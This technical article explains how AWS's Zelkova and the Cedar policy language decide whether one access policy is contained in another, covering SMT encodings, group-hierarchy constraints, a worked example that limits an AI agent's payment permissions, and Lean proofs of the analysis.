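For the other half, take a program M with a fixed amount of memory, and record the full contents of its memory after every step. Each entry in the record has the same length, so a memory cell and the same cell one step later are always the same distance apart. A pattern such as `*x???y*`, with the right number of question marks, matches every record in which x wrongly turns into y, where x may include neighbouring cells. A list of such patterns covers every possible error. Let policy A allow resource names that begin with M's starting memory and contain its finishing state, and let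 policy B allow every name that contains an error. Then A is contained in B exactly when M never finishes. The similar construction for Rego made containment undecidable because the record could describe unlimited memory, but here the number of question marks fixes the amount of memory, so the problem stays decidable.

Ordinary policies don't resemble this construction. In a random sample of one million Zelkova queries, 99% took less than 160 milliseconds, including the time to read and translate the policies. The sample came from AWS's normal traffic, which includes routine scans, so it is good evidence of Zelkova's speed in everyday use but only weak evidence of how it handles policies deliberately written to be hard to analyse.

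### What a warning means

Torlak describes Zelkova's encoding as sound but, unlike Cedar's, not complete. Zelkova may therefore report a violation that does not correspond to any request AWS could receive.

Torlak does not explain where the incompleteness comes from. One possible source is that the formulas above treat the principal, action and resource as independent strings. AWS would never produce most combinations of these strings, such as a request to delete a bucket (S3's top-level storage container) that names a single file as its resource. If two policies differ only on impossible requests, the solver will report a difference unless extra constraints rule those requests out. Someone has to write these constraints for each AWS service and keep them up to date.

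A refusal can also be unrelated to what the policies mean, because Zelkova returns "unknown" if a solver runs out of time or a policy contains something it can't handle. So a user can skip the review after a pass, but someone should look at the policy after a warning. The 2018 version made that review harder because it returned only a verdict. Backes and colleagues listed returning a concrete request as future work.

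The soundness claim depends on a handwritten translation. Torlak notes that Zelkova, unlike Cedar's analysis, has not been formally verified, and suggests that the proof method used for Cedar could also work for Zelkova.

### The check for new access

In 2018, Zelkova mostly ran in the background. The console for S3, AWS's file storage service, used it to label buckets "Public" or "Not Public". To check another property, a user could write it as a second policy. For example, the property "only the university's private network may read files" becomes a policy with one statement that allows reading from that network and another that allows every action except reading. Any policy contained in this one has the property.

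AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced a way for customers to make such comparisons themselves. IAM Access Analyzer is a service for finding unintended access, and its check for edits is called CheckNoNewAccess. As Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* explains, the service translates both versions and has a solver search for a request that satisfies

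$$P_{\text{new}} \land \lnot P_{\text{old}}$$

This is the counterexample formula for "the new policy is contained in the old one". In Amazon Science's example, the old policy lets anyone upload files to a bucket. A developer restricts uploads to a single account but also adds permission to delete the bucket, and the added permission makes the check fail. In an example from AWS, the old policy lets users start and stop virtual machines tagged with their own name, and the new one drops the tag condition. That check also fails, although the list of actions is unchanged.

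The "old" policy can be an earlier version or a reference policy, according to AWS's reference page *CheckNoNewAccess*. A company can therefore test every new policy against one fixed limit on access. Another check looks for particular permissions, such as deleting a bucket. A third, which AWS added in July 2024, looks for public access.

According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the console highlights the statement that grants new access, and AWS charges for each such check. Amazon Science describes a similar message that gives the statement's position in the policy. The developer then knows where to look, but not which request would be allowed. AWS suggests automatically approving policies that pass and having the security team inspect the rest, which is sensible for a check that is sound but incomplete.

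Use of Zelkova has grown a great deal. Backes and colleagues reported between a few million and tens of millions of invocations a day in 2018. Torlak's 2026 paper gives a figure of a billion a day, but that figure dates from 2022 and appears to count calls to solvers. The number of policy questions may be smaller, because Zelkova sends each question to several solvers at once and takes the first answer. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* also gives about a billion calls a day, but for a single solver, cvc5, across several AWS products, including Access Analyzer.

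### When several policies apply at once

CheckNoNewAccess compares two individual policies, but AWS often consults several for one request. An identity-based policy is attached to a user or role and describes what that user or role may do. A resource-based policy is attached to a resource, such as a bucket, and describes who may use it. Organisations can set further limits. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show that no simple combination of Zelkova's results for the separate policies gives the right decision.

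In the example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a bucket called Photo in account 222. The bucket's policy does not name Ace, but in two of the three cases it grants access to account 111 as a whole.

| Case | Ace's own policy allows it | Bucket policy allows Ace | Bucket policy allows account 111 | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | deny |
| B | yes | no | no | deny |
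| C | yes | no | yes | allow |

The second and third columns show Zelkova's verdicts on Ace's request. These verdicts are the same in cases B and C, but AWS allows the request in one case and denies it in the other, so no rule based only on the two verdicts can be right in both. They leave out that account 222 can trust account 111, which then passes the access on to Ace. To include this, the analysis has to evaluate the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. If no policy explicitly denies the request, AWS allows it when Ace's own policy allows it and the bucket's policy allows either Ace or account 111.

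Comparing single policies can therefore give a false alarm. If Ace's own policy gains permission to read Photo while the bucket's policy grants nothing, the edit counts as new access, but Ace still can't read the bucket.

The opposite error, where the comparison misses new access, is worse. Suppose Ace and Photo are in the same account, where a grant to Ace in the bucket's policy is enough by itself. The bucket's policy lets Ace read Photo, but an explicit deny in Ace's own policy overrides that grant. The rest of Ace's policy only allows listing buckets. A developer then deletes the deny statement. Taken alone, the old and new versions of Ace's policy allow the same requests, so the formula $P_{\text{new}} \land \lnot P_{\text{old}}$ has no solution, even though Ace can now read Photo.

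This is the same problem as with XACML's third answer. A single IAM policy can allow a request, explicitly deny it or not mention it, and the last two have different effects when another policy allows the request. The edit would fail the stricter definition from Dougherty and colleagues, which also requires the smaller policy to deny everything that the larger one denies.

Barnett and colleagues instead analyse the combined effect of all the policies. Their tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, describes in a small language how AWS's authorization engine combines policies, and calls Zelkova for each policy with the appropriate principal to produce a single formula for a solver. Before changing the limits that apply across its organisation, one team at Amazon uses the tool to check that the new limits don't permit anything that should never be allowed or block anything its applications need.

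To test the model, Barnett and colleagues generated about 1,500 cases covering the possible combinations of policy types and outcomes. The model matched the real engine on all of them. A separate program they wrote from AWS's public documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS has since corrected the documentation. The tests assumed that Zelkova handles each individual policy correctly, so they check only how the model combines policies. Of a million requests to the tool, 99% took at most 349 milliseconds. In 2025 the tool was an internal service, and AWS was still building versions for customers.

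### Roles held by AI agents

An agent uses AWS services under an IAM role, whose permissions are defined in ordinary policy documents. CheckNoNewAccess can therefore compare two versions of an agent's policy but, as with any other policy, it does not flag deleted deny statements.

Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, a 2026 retrospective, presents IAM Access Analyzer as a way for customers to find unintended access to their resources. For limiting what agents do, it names a different product, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which AWS built on Cedar. An IAM policy can restrict an agent's calls to AWS itself, but a tool such as send_payment is usually a function in the customer's own application, and IAM has no action for it.

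## How Cedar turns a policy into a decidable formula

AWS built Zelkova for a policy language that already existed. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar and its analysis together and left out features that the analysis could not handle exactly. Cedar also lets each application define its own principals, actions and resources, so a Cedar policy can govern send_payment.

### Rules, entities and the schema

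A Cedar rule consists of an effect (permit or forbid), a scope and optional conditions. The scope limits the principal, action and resource to which the rule applies. The conditions add further tests, each introduced by `when` or `unless`. In Cedar, the parent policy from the payment example is a single rule:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource in Group::"approved"
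) when {
  context.amount <= 1000
};
```

Agents, payees, groups and actions are all entities in Cedar, each identified by a type and a name, as in `Group::"approved"`. The entity store holds every entity's attributes and its ancestors, which are the groups it belongs to directly or through other groups. The expression `x in y` is true if x and y are the same entity or y is an ancestor of x. Cutler and colleagues' main example is TinyTodo, a to-do-list application. A user can share a list with the interns by adding the interns' team to the list's group of readers, which lets every intern read the list without a change to any rule.

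To evaluate a rule, Cedar joins its scope and conditions with "and", after negating any `unless` condition. The resulting expression is true, false or an error, and the rule applies only if it is true. For a policy set with permit rules $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and forbid rules $F_1, \dots, F_k$, the rule that forbid overrides permit means that a request with its entity store $x$ gets through if

$$\big(P_1(x) \lor \dots \lor P_n(x)\big) \land \lnot\big(F_1(x) \lor \dots \lor F_k(x)\big)$$

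The order of the rules makes no difference.

An error is more dangerous in a forbid rule than in a permit rule, because it stops the rule from blocking requests rather than from granting them. A misspelled attribute name can cause such an error. Cedar's validation guide shows a rule that tests `principal.numberOfLatpops`, an attribute that no employee has. A forbid rule with that condition would never block anyone.

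To catch such mistakes, developers write a schema. This one fits the payment example:

```
entity Agent;
entity Group in [Group];
entity Payee in [Group];
action send_payment appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Payee],
  context: { amount: Long }
};
```

`Long` is Cedar's 64-bit integer type. The second and third lines allow groups and payees to belong to groups, but the schema does not specify which payee belongs to which group.

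Cedar's validator type-checks every rule against the schema once for each request environment, Cutler and colleagues' term for a permitted combination of action, principal type and resource type. Checking each environment separately avoids false alarms. For example, a TinyTodo rule for the action "GetList" uses `resource.readers`, but "CreateList" applies to the application as a whole, which has no readers. When the validator checks the rule for "CreateList", the test on the action is always false, so the validator skips the rest of the expression and does not report a missing attribute. A rule must test for an optional attribute with `has` before using it.

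Some typing rules exist to make the translation into formulas possible. Each term in an SMT formula has exactly one type, so Cedar allows no subtypes among entity types. In an example from Cedar's book of accepted proposals, the validator rejects the expression `if context.sudo then Admin::"root" else principal` when the principal is a User, because the result could be either an Admin or a User. The validator also rejects an empty set written directly in a policy, because it cannot infer the type of the set's elements.

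Validation is optional, according to Cedar's operator reference, and an application can evaluate policies that fail it. But the analysis may fail with type errors unless the policies first go through the type checker, according to Cedar's documentation of the analysis code.

### What the language leaves out

Cedar has no general loops or recursion, and a rule cannot define a function or use the result of another rule. The translator can therefore go through an expression once, piece by piece, and produce a finite formula that captures everything the expression can do. Unrestricted loops or Datalog-style recursion would make containment undecidable. Authorization most often needs recursion to check membership through nested groups. Cedar provides the built-in operator `in` for this, and the entity store already lists all of an entity's ancestors, so no rule has to compute them.

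Cedar also cannot apply a condition to every element of a set. A rule can test whether a set contains a value, overlaps another set or includes it, but it cannot require all the port numbers in a request to be at least 8000. A proposal, Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023), would have allowed this:

```
context.portNumbers.all? >= 8000
```

The proposal was based on similar operators in IAM and XACML. The Cedar team accepted it in November 2023, revised it because of problems with analysis, and rejected it in May 2024 after finding that the revision was still not analysable. Allowing comparisons only with constants might have solved the problem, but the team doubted that the operators would still be useful enough.

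The obstacle is the phrase "for all". As a formula, the condition on ports reads

$$\forall n\ (n \in \text{portNumbers} \rightarrow n \ge 8000)$$

The quantifier $\forall$ requires a solver to establish that a statement holds for every possible value. There are infinitely many possible strings and entities, and no general procedure can always do this. If a formula has no quantifiers, the solver only has to find values for a fixed, finite list of unknowns.

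Cedar rules can compare strings for equality or match them with `like`, whose only wildcard is `*`, but they cannot join strings, measure their length or extract substrings. The pattern after `like` is fixed in the policy rather than taken from the request, so a finite automaton can recognise the strings that match it. Richer operations would lose this guarantee. For example, it is a long-standing open question whether any procedure can solve all equations between joined strings when the formula also constrains their lengths.

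Cedar's functions `decimal` and `ip` convert strings into decimal numbers and IP addresses. At run time they accept any string expression, but the validator accepts only string literals, as in `decimal("12.25")`. The translator can therefore compute the value in advance, and the formula does not have to describe parsing.

These limits still apply to Cedar, and they shaped at least one feature added since the 2024 paper. The GitHub users apg and khieta (2024) proposed a type for dates and times with separate components, such as year, month and day. Torlak replied that the proposal was "out of bounds of what's analyzable". Not every combination of components is a real date, and because Cedar allows sets of any type, excluding impossible dates from sets would require quantifiers. Cedar later adopted a version that stores a time as a single count of milliseconds, so there are no components to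 constrain.

Torlak's SymCert, the later implementation of the analysis, covers all features of Cedar 4.4, including dates and durations, entity types with a fixed list of members, and tags, which are key-value pairs attached to entities. None of these features adds loops or conditions on every element of a set. Cedar's Rust library had reached version 4.11.1 by June 2026, so Torlak's claim of full coverage does not extend to the latest releases.

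### From policy to formula

Cutler and colleagues call their translator a symbolic compiler. It handles one request environment at a time and replaces the variable `action` with the environment's action. In the environment for send_payment, the test `action == Action::"send_payment"` becomes true. Every valid request belongs to exactly one environment, so one policy is contained in another if it is contained in each environment.

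The compiler first translates the types:

| In Cedar | In the formula |
|---|---|
| Boolean, string | Boolean, string |
| 64-bit integer | bit vector of length 64 |
| set | finite set |
| entity type | datatype with one field, the entity's name |
| record | datatype with one field per attribute |
| optional attribute | field that holds either a value or "none" |

A solver can express the addition or comparison of two bit vectors as a large combination of "and", "or" and "not" over the individual bits, so bit-vector arithmetic is decidable. Arithmetic on unlimited integers can be undecidable, because no procedure can solve every equation that multiplies unknown integers together. The 2024 version of Cedar requires one factor in a multiplication to be a constant, but bit-vector arithmetic would be decidable without this restriction.

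The datatypes in the table are algebraic datatypes, whose values consist of named fields. A payee has a single field, its name, so two payees are equal exactly when their names are, and there are as many possible payees as strings. The standard language for SMT solvers does not include finite sets, so Cedar uses the version offered by the solver cvc5.

The compiler then represents the request's principal, resource and context as unknown constants of the right types, and the entity store as a collection of uninterpreted functions. The only constraint on an uninterpreted function is that equal inputs give equal outputs, so the solver may choose any table of values for it. Each entity type has one function that returns an entity's attributes, and a separate function for each type of ancestor that returns the entity's ancestors of that type. A single formula thus covers every entity store that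 fits the schema. For example, the TinyTodo test `principal in resource.readers` becomes the statement that the team in the resource's `readers` field belongs to the set of teams that the ancestor function returns for the principal.

Finally, to handle errors, the compiler translates every expression into an option value, which is either "some" followed by an ordinary value or "none" for an error. An operation on "none" gives "none", except where Cedar would never have evaluated the faulty part. A rule applies if its option value is "some true".

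The following policy shows why this matters. A developer wants to keep each payment, together with a fee of 5, within the limit of 1000:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource in Group::"approved"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount + 5 > 1000
};
```

In ordinary arithmetic, this policy allows payments of at most 995 to approved payees and is contained in the parent. But if the amount is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest 64-bit integer, adding 5 causes an overflow. The condition ends in an error, so the forbid rule does not apply and the payment goes through. An analysis that used unlimited integers or ignored errors would miss this counterexample. The validator doesn't catch the problem either. In an example from Cedar's documentation, reproduced by Context7, a subtraction passes validation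 and then overflows. The developer can fix the policy by moving the limit into the permit rule as `context.amount + 5 <= 1000`, because the permit rule then does not apply if the addition overflows.

Cedar's analysis does not cover one kind of error, which occurs when a rule reads the attributes of an entity that is missing from the entity store. The analysis represents attributes with an uninterpreted function that returns them for every possible entity, so it considers only stores without such dangling references. Torlak explains that almost every interesting property would fail otherwise, because a store with missing data would be a counterexample. The application therefore has to load every entity that its policies and requests mention. If it leaves out a payee whose attributes a forbid rule needs, the rule will not block the payment, even if the analysis proved that it would.

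### Group membership without quantifiers

Uninterpreted functions leave the solver too much freedom with groups. In a real entity store, no group is its own ancestor, and if x belongs to y and y belongs to z, then x belongs to z. The first property is called acyclicity and the second transitivity. Cutler and colleagues show what happens if the formula omits them, using this expression:

```
Team::"A" in Team::"B" && Team::"B" in Team::"A"
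```

This condition can never be true, because two different teams cannot each be inside the other. But an unconstrained ancestor function can make it true by returning {B} for team A and {A} for team B. If a developer asked whether a rule with this condition could ever apply, the solver would return a store that cannot exist, and the analysis would no longer be complete.

The obvious remedy is to state both properties for all teams. With $T(x)$ for the set of teams that are ancestors of team $x$:

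$$\begin{aligned}
&\forall x\ \ x \notin T(x)\\
&\forall x\, \forall y\ \ \big(y \in T(x) \rightarrow T(y) \subseteq T(x)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

This is correct, but it reintroduces the quantifiers that the language design had excluded. Any string can be a team's name, so the quantifiers range over infinitely many teams. Cutler and colleagues report that the encoding becomes undecidable and that solvers time out or return "unknown".

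Their solution relies on Cedar having no loops and no way to impose a condition on every element of a set. A Cedar expression can therefore depend on only a finite number of entities, one for each place in its text where an entity appears. Cutler and colleagues call this set the expression's footprint. The footprint of the example contains just teams A and B. The footprint of `principal in resource.readers` has three members, the principal, the resource and `resource.readers`. The members may be unknown, since `resource.readers` could be any team, but their number is fixed.

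The compiler then states acyclicity and transitivity only for members of the footprint. For teams A and B, the constraints are:

$$\begin{aligned}
&A \notin T(A), \qquad B \notin T(B)\\
&B \in T(A) \rightarrow T(B) \subseteq T(A)\\
&A \in T(B) \rightarrow T(A) \subseteq T(B)
\end{aligned}$$

These constraints are "grounded", meaning that they refer to particular terms and have no quantifiers. They are enough to exclude the impossible store. The expression requires $B \in T(A)$ and $A \in T(B)$. The first gives $T(B) \subseteq T(A)$, so by the second, $A$ must also be in $T(A)$. But $A$ cannot be its own ancestor, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

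The solver can still return invalid ancestors for entities outside the footprint. In Torlak's example, a policy allows users to take introductory courses in the category "CS", and the solver's answer makes another category, "All", its own ancestor. This is harmless because the rules never use the ancestors of "All". To turn the answer into a real entity store, Torlak's method keeps the solver's ancestors for the entities in the footprint and gives every other entity none. An entity without ancestors cannot be part of a cycle or violate transitivity, and the change does not affect the decision on the request.

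The drawback is the number of constraints, since transitivity needs one for each pair of footprint members that the schema allows to be linked. Doubling the number of entities in the policies can roughly quadruple the constraints. Torlak's version reduces the footprint by leaving out expressions that Cedar cannot reach in the environment under analysis.

### The payment example in full

The first child policy allows payments of up to 200 to suppliers:

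```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource in Group::"suppliers"
) when {
  context.amount <= 200
};
```

The second child policy has the same scope and a longer condition:

```
context.amount <= 200 && resource in Group::"approved"
```

Neither the parent policy nor the child policies name a principal. If the parent named the main agent and a child named the helper, any payment the child allowed would be a counterexample, because the parent would not allow the helper to do anything. To compare a delegated permission with the original, both policies must therefore leave the principal open or name the same one.

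In the environment for send_payment, the formula has these ingredients:

- $p$, an unknown payee, and $m$, an unknown 64-bit amount
- $s$ and $a$, the groups "suppliers" and "approved"
- $G$, an uninterpreted function from a payee to the set of its groups
- $H$, an uninterpreted function from a group to the set of groups that contain it

No expression in these policies can end in an error. The schema makes the amount a required part of the context, and comparing two integers cannot overflow. The compiler can therefore simplify the option values away. The test on the action is true, and `resource in Group::"suppliers"` becomes $s \in G(p)$. A counterexample to "the first child is contained in the parent" must satisfy

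$$s \in G(p) \land m \le 200 \land \lnot\big(a \in G(p) \land m \le 1000\big)$$

The footprint consists of $p$, $s$ and $a$, along with the action, which belongs to no group. It produces six grounded constraints:

$$\begin{aligned}
&s \notin H(s), \qquad a \notin H(a)\\
&s \in G(p) \rightarrow H(s) \subseteq G(p)\\
&a \in G(p) \rightarrow H(a) \subseteq G(p)\\
&a \in H(s) \rightarrow H(a) \subseteq H(s)\\
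&s \in H(a) \rightarrow H(s) \subseteq H(a)
\end{aligned}$$

In one solution, $p$ is the payee named "Harbor Paper", $m = 150$, $G(p) = \{s\}$, and $H$ returns the empty set for every group. The first two conditions of the formula hold. The bracketed expression is false because $a$ is not in $G(p)$, so its negation is true. All six constraints also hold.

In the counterexample, the request is a payment of 150 to Harbor Paper. In the entity store, Harbor Paper belongs to "suppliers", and "suppliers" belongs to no other group. The store must also include the group "approved", which has no members, because the parent policy mentions it. A solver would probably choose less natural values, such as an empty string for the payee's name and a negative amount, since Cedar's integers can be negative. All three policies permit negative payments to a payee in both groups. A containment check does not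 reveal this oversight, because the parent policy has it too.

For the second child, the formula gains one condition:

$$s \in G(p) \land m \le 200 \land a \in G(p) \land \lnot\big(a \in G(p) \land m \le 1000\big)$$

If $a \in G(p)$ is true, the amount would have to be both at most 200 and above 1000. This holds for any payee and any values of $G$ and $H$, so the formula is unsatisfiable for every entity store. Cedar's function for this comparison, `implies?`, would return no counterexample here. For the first child, it would return a request and entity store like those above.

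The proof for the second child does not need the grounded constraints. A third version does. Suppose the developer drops the test on the payee and requires the whole group of suppliers to be inside the approved group:

```
context.amount <= 200 &&
Group::"suppliers" in Group::"approved"
```

The new condition becomes $a \in H(s)$, because the two groups are different entities. The formula for a counterexample is

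$$s \in G(p) \land m \le 200 \land a \in H(s) \land \lnot\big(a \in G(p) \land m \le 1000\big)$$

Without constraints, the solver could choose $G(p) = \{s\}$ and $H(s) = \{a\}$, and report a supplier that is not approved even though all suppliers are approved. The constraint $s \in G(p) \rightarrow H(s) \subseteq G(p)$ prevents this by requiring $a$ to be in $G(p)$. A counterexample would then again need an amount both above 1000 and at most 200, which is impossible, so the third version is contained in the parent.

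### Which facts about groups count

The first child fails even if the company has approved all its suppliers, because the solver constructs its own entity store and doesn't use the company's data. A fact about group membership affects the result only if the policies require it.

The second child policy tests each payee, so an unapproved supplier gets no payment and the others are unaffected. The third tests whether the group "suppliers" is in "approved". If a clerk removes it, the rule stops applying and the helper can pay nobody, even suppliers that are still approved individually. Both policies stay safe after any later change to the data because they check the relevant fact with each request.

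A company with many child policies can instead write the requirement once, as a forbid rule that applies to every payment:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource
) unless {
  resource in Group::"approved"
};
```

With this rule, the first child produces a formula equivalent to the second child's and passes the check. The proof covers the two rules together, so whoever deploys the first child must keep the forbid rule in force alongside it at all times.

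Groups of actions are an exception because the schema lists which actions belong to which group. The compiler takes these memberships from the schema, and the solver cannot change them. If the schema places send_payment in a group called "spending", a rule for "spending" applies to send_payment in every store the analysis covers. Editing the schema can therefore make a containment result outdated, even if the policies stay the same.

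### Solving time and worst-case cost

Cutler and colleagues' 2024 evaluation includes a case where the result depends on the schema. The evaluation compares rules that cover a list of actions with separate rules for each action, using policies for three example applications: TinyTodo, a document store modelled on Google Drive, and a code-hosting service modelled on GitHub. One rule for the code-hosting service permits any action `in` a list of two, writeRepository and triageRepository. The alternative is a pair of rules that use `==`, one for each action.

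The two versions are equivalent as long as neither action is also a group. For the faulty variant, the researchers added an action to the schema and made it a member of writeRepository. The rule with `in` now permits the new action and the rules with `==` do not. The analysis distinguished the two situations in all three applications. These are the median times over 50 runs, in milliseconds:

| Application | Equivalent: encode + solve | Faulty: encode + solve |
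|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 27.1 + 33.8 | 29.9 + 40.9 |
| Document store | 16.4 + 28.9 | 19.6 + 34.9 |
| TinyTodo | 52.2 + 67.4 | 56.2 + 77.3 |

Cutler and colleagues report an average of 75.1 milliseconds to encode and solve, which is close to the mean for the equivalent versions alone. The faulty versions average about 86 milliseconds, mostly because the extra action requires another call to the solver. Checking equivalence means checking containment in both directions, so a one-way check on the same policies should take a similar time or less. These checks are fast enough to run on every edit, and probably each time an agent delegates a permission. But all three applications are small examples. Cutler and colleagues wrote TinyTodo and adapted the other two from OpenFGA's samples, so the evaluation does not test policies written to be hard to analyse.

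Neither Cutler and colleagues nor Torlak gives a worst-case bound for the analysis. The quadratic bound in the 2024 paper applies to evaluating a single request. Deciding containment is harder, since it is at least as hard as the problem that SAT solvers face, for which every known method takes exponential time on some inputs. Suppose the context holds a list of true-or-false values, policy A permits a request if a given formula over these values is true, and policy B permits nothing. Then A is contained in B exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

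Backes and colleagues state PSPACE-completeness for IAM, which would be an even higher bound. But the construction that explains this result uses the wildcard `?`, which Cedar's `like` lacks, so the construction does not carry over directly.

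## What has been proved about Cedar's analysis, and what is trusted

A mistake in translating policies into formulas could make Cedar's analysis accept a child policy that allows more than its parent, and the mistake might go unnoticed until an agent used the extra permission. Cedar's developers have therefore written machine-checked proofs for most of the analysis. The proofs don't cover the solver, and they apply to a model of the software rather than the production code.

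### The proof in 2024

By the time their paper came out in 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved by hand that the encoding is sound and complete. They had also written the encoder in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs about programs and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They had not yet finished the Lean proofs for the encoder.

Torlak, a co-author of that paper, later described the paper proof more narrowly, as showing only that the symbolic compiler is correct, and only for part of the language. There was also no method for turning a solver's answer into a real request and entity store. Without one, nobody could prove that the whole analysis is complete, meaning that every violation it reports is real.

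### The four parts of SymCert

Torlak's SymCert, a Lean framework for building proved analyses of Cedar policies, fills these gaps. It appeared in the proceedings of FMCAD (2026), a conference on formal methods. SymCert consists of a symbolic compiler, a symbolic authorizer, a hierarchy enforcer and a counterexample extractor. Together with a solver, they check whether the first child policy is contained in the parent as follows:

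1. The compiler translates each rule into a formula about an unknown request and entity store.
2. The authorizer combines these into one formula per policy set, following Cedar's rules for permit and forbid.
3. The hierarchy enforcer adds constraints that keep group membership acyclic and transitive within the footprint, the finite set of entities whose data the policies can look up.
4. The solver searches for values that make the child's formula true and the parent's false. If none exist, the child is contained in the parent.
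5. If the solver finds such values, the extractor turns them into a concrete request and entity store, such as the payment of 150 to Harbor Paper.

Torlak proved every step correct except the solver's.

### From the solver's tables to an entity store

The extractor has to handle two differences between a solver's answer and a real entity store. The answer may include impossible group memberships outside the footprint, and it describes infinitely many entities, while a store is finite.

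Torlak's course example from the previous section shows both. The policy permits courses in the category "CS" at level "100", and the analysis asks whether it denies every request. It doesn't, so the solver returns a request by a user to take a course called "Lean 101", along with a table for each function in the formula. A table lists finitely many inputs and gives a default value for all others. Here the solver used only default values:

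| Function | Solver's answer | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Categories that contain a course | CS and All, for every course | CS and All for Lean 101, none for other courses |
| Categories that contain a category | All, for every category | All for CS, none for other categories |
| Level of a course | "100", for every course | unchanged |

The footprint includes Lean 101 and CS but not All, so no constraint stopped the solver from making All contain itself. The repair removes the ancestors of every entity outside the footprint, which breaks the cycle.

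The extractor then lists every entity that occurs in the policies, the request or the repaired tables, including the default values. In the example, these are the user, the action, Lean 101, CS and All. The list is finite because each table has finitely many rows and one default, and each of these mentions finitely many entities. The extractor looks up the attributes and ancestors of each listed entity and writes them into the store. Any entity these values refer to also comes from the tables, so it is already on the list and the store has no dangling references.

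The finite store and the infinite tables give the same decision. If a store contains every entity mentioned in the policies, the request and the store's own data, adding more entities cannot change how Cedar evaluates the policies.

### What the containment theorems state

SymCert's containment analysis is called verifyImplies. Cedar's documentation of the Lean proofs gives two theorems about the formula that it produces for a pair of policy sets in one request environment:

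- **Soundness:** If the formula has no solution, then Cedar allows a request under the second policy set whenever it allows that request under the first, for every request and entity store in that environment.
- **Completeness:** If the formula has a solution, then some request and entity store exist for which Cedar allows the request under the first policy set and denies it under the second.

Both theorems cover only entity stores that have no dangling references and whose group membership is acyclic and transitive.

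The theorems are about whether a solution exists, which the analysis relies on the solver to determine. Torlak's versions of such theorems therefore assume that the solver is correct. Torlak also states that the formulas belong to a decidable part of the solver's language, but none of the paper's eight theorems proves this.

### Why the compiler's proof is short

The main theorem about the compiler is that compiling an expression and then filling in its unknowns gives the same result as filling in the unknowns first and running Cedar's ordinary evaluator.

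Torlak splits this into two properties. Let $e$ be a Cedar expression and $\hat{x}$ a request and entity store with unknowns. Let $I$ be the solver's values for the unknowns, and write $I(\cdot)$ for filling them in:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Interpretability:}\quad & I(\text{compile}(e,\hat{x})) = \text{compile}(e, I(\hat{x}))\\
\text{Reducibility:}\quad & \text{compile}(e, I(\hat{x})) = \text{evaluate}(e, I(\hat{x}))
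\end{aligned}$$

Interpretability means that it makes no difference whether one fills in the values before or after compiling. Reducibility means that when no unknowns are left, the compiler gives the same result as the evaluator. Putting the two equations together gives the theorem:

$$I(\text{compile}(e,\hat{x})) = \text{evaluate}(e, I(\hat{x}))$$

(The equals sign ignores a difference in notation between Cedar values and formula values.)

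The first child policy contains the condition `context.amount <= 200`. With an unknown amount $m$, the compiler produces $m \le 200$, and filling in 150 for $m$ gives "true". If 150 is filled in before compilation, the compiler translates $150 \le 200$ and immediately simplifies it to "true". Interpretability guarantees that these results agree, and reducibility guarantees that the evaluator also returns "true".

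The compiler can simplify like this because it builds every formula with small functions, one for each operator. For example, the function for "not" turns "true" into "false" and removes a double negation. Torlak proved both properties once for each function, and the proofs for larger expressions follow from the proofs for their parts. The other SymCert components use the same functions, so their proofs can reuse these results.

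An earlier proof attempt used Dafny, another language for writing verified programs, and handled the whole theorem at once, so each step had to deal with evaluation, compilation and the solver's values together. The proof took about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. In Lean, the final step from the two properties to the theorem takes four lines, though thousands of lines of supporting proof come before it.

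### How much work the proofs took

Torlak counted the lines of Lean code in the models, which are programs that can run, and in the proofs about them:

| Part | Lines of model | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas and operator functions | 1,059 | 10,018 |
| Compiler | 318 | 6,520 |
| Authorizer | 16 | 411 |
| Enforcer and extractor | 280 | 4,798 |
| Solver interface | 566 | none |
| Total | 2,239 | 21,747 |

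The proofs took 505 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks for one person. Doing them revealed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors.

New analyses take little work to add once these parts exist. Torlak used them to build five analyses that an internal AWS service offers. Three compare two policy sets, checking whether one is contained in the other, whether they are equivalent, or whether they have no allowed request in common. The other two check whether a single policy set allows everything or denies everything. All five share a helper function, and writing and proving them took one working day.

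Changes to Cedar need new proofs too. Adding support for lists of fixed entity names took 22 lines and a few minutes, because SymCert already handled actions in the same way. Adding tags took four days. A developer who was new to Lean added dates and times in eight days and 2,537 lines. SymCert covers version 4.4 of the Cedar language. According to Cedar's release history, that version dates from June 2025 and corresponds to versions 4.5.0 to 4.8.2 of the software library.

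### Trusting the solver

Cedar's Lean code supports only one solver, cvc5, which it runs as a separate process and exchanges text with. The 566 unproved lines in the table above turn formulas into text and read the solver's values back, so a bug in them could produce a wrong result even if cvc5 made no mistake.

An incorrect counterexample is easy to detect, because anyone can run Cedar's authorizer on the request and entity store to see whether the two policies disagree. The sample code for Cedar's Rust library includes such a check. But when the solver reports that no counterexample exists, there is no request to test, and a mistake would make the analysis accept a policy that allows requests its parent denies.

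Solvers have made this kind of mistake. Winterer and Su (2024) call cvc5 very reliable, but they show a formula with sines and tangents that it declared unsatisfiable even though $a = -1$ satisfies it. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes another bug, which the team found while testing its own verification tool. Cedar's formulas use neither trigonometry nor finite fields, so these bugs do not affect its results, but they show that the solver's correctness is a substantial assumption.

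A solver needs less trust if it writes out its reasoning as a certificate that a separate, simpler program checks. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* uses AWS IAM as its motivating example, and AWS's announcement of the Cedar tools mentions that the solver constructs a mathematical proof. But Torlak's theorems assume that the solver is correct, and Cedar's command-line tool does not request a proof when it starts a user-supplied copy of cvc5.

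### Trusting the production code

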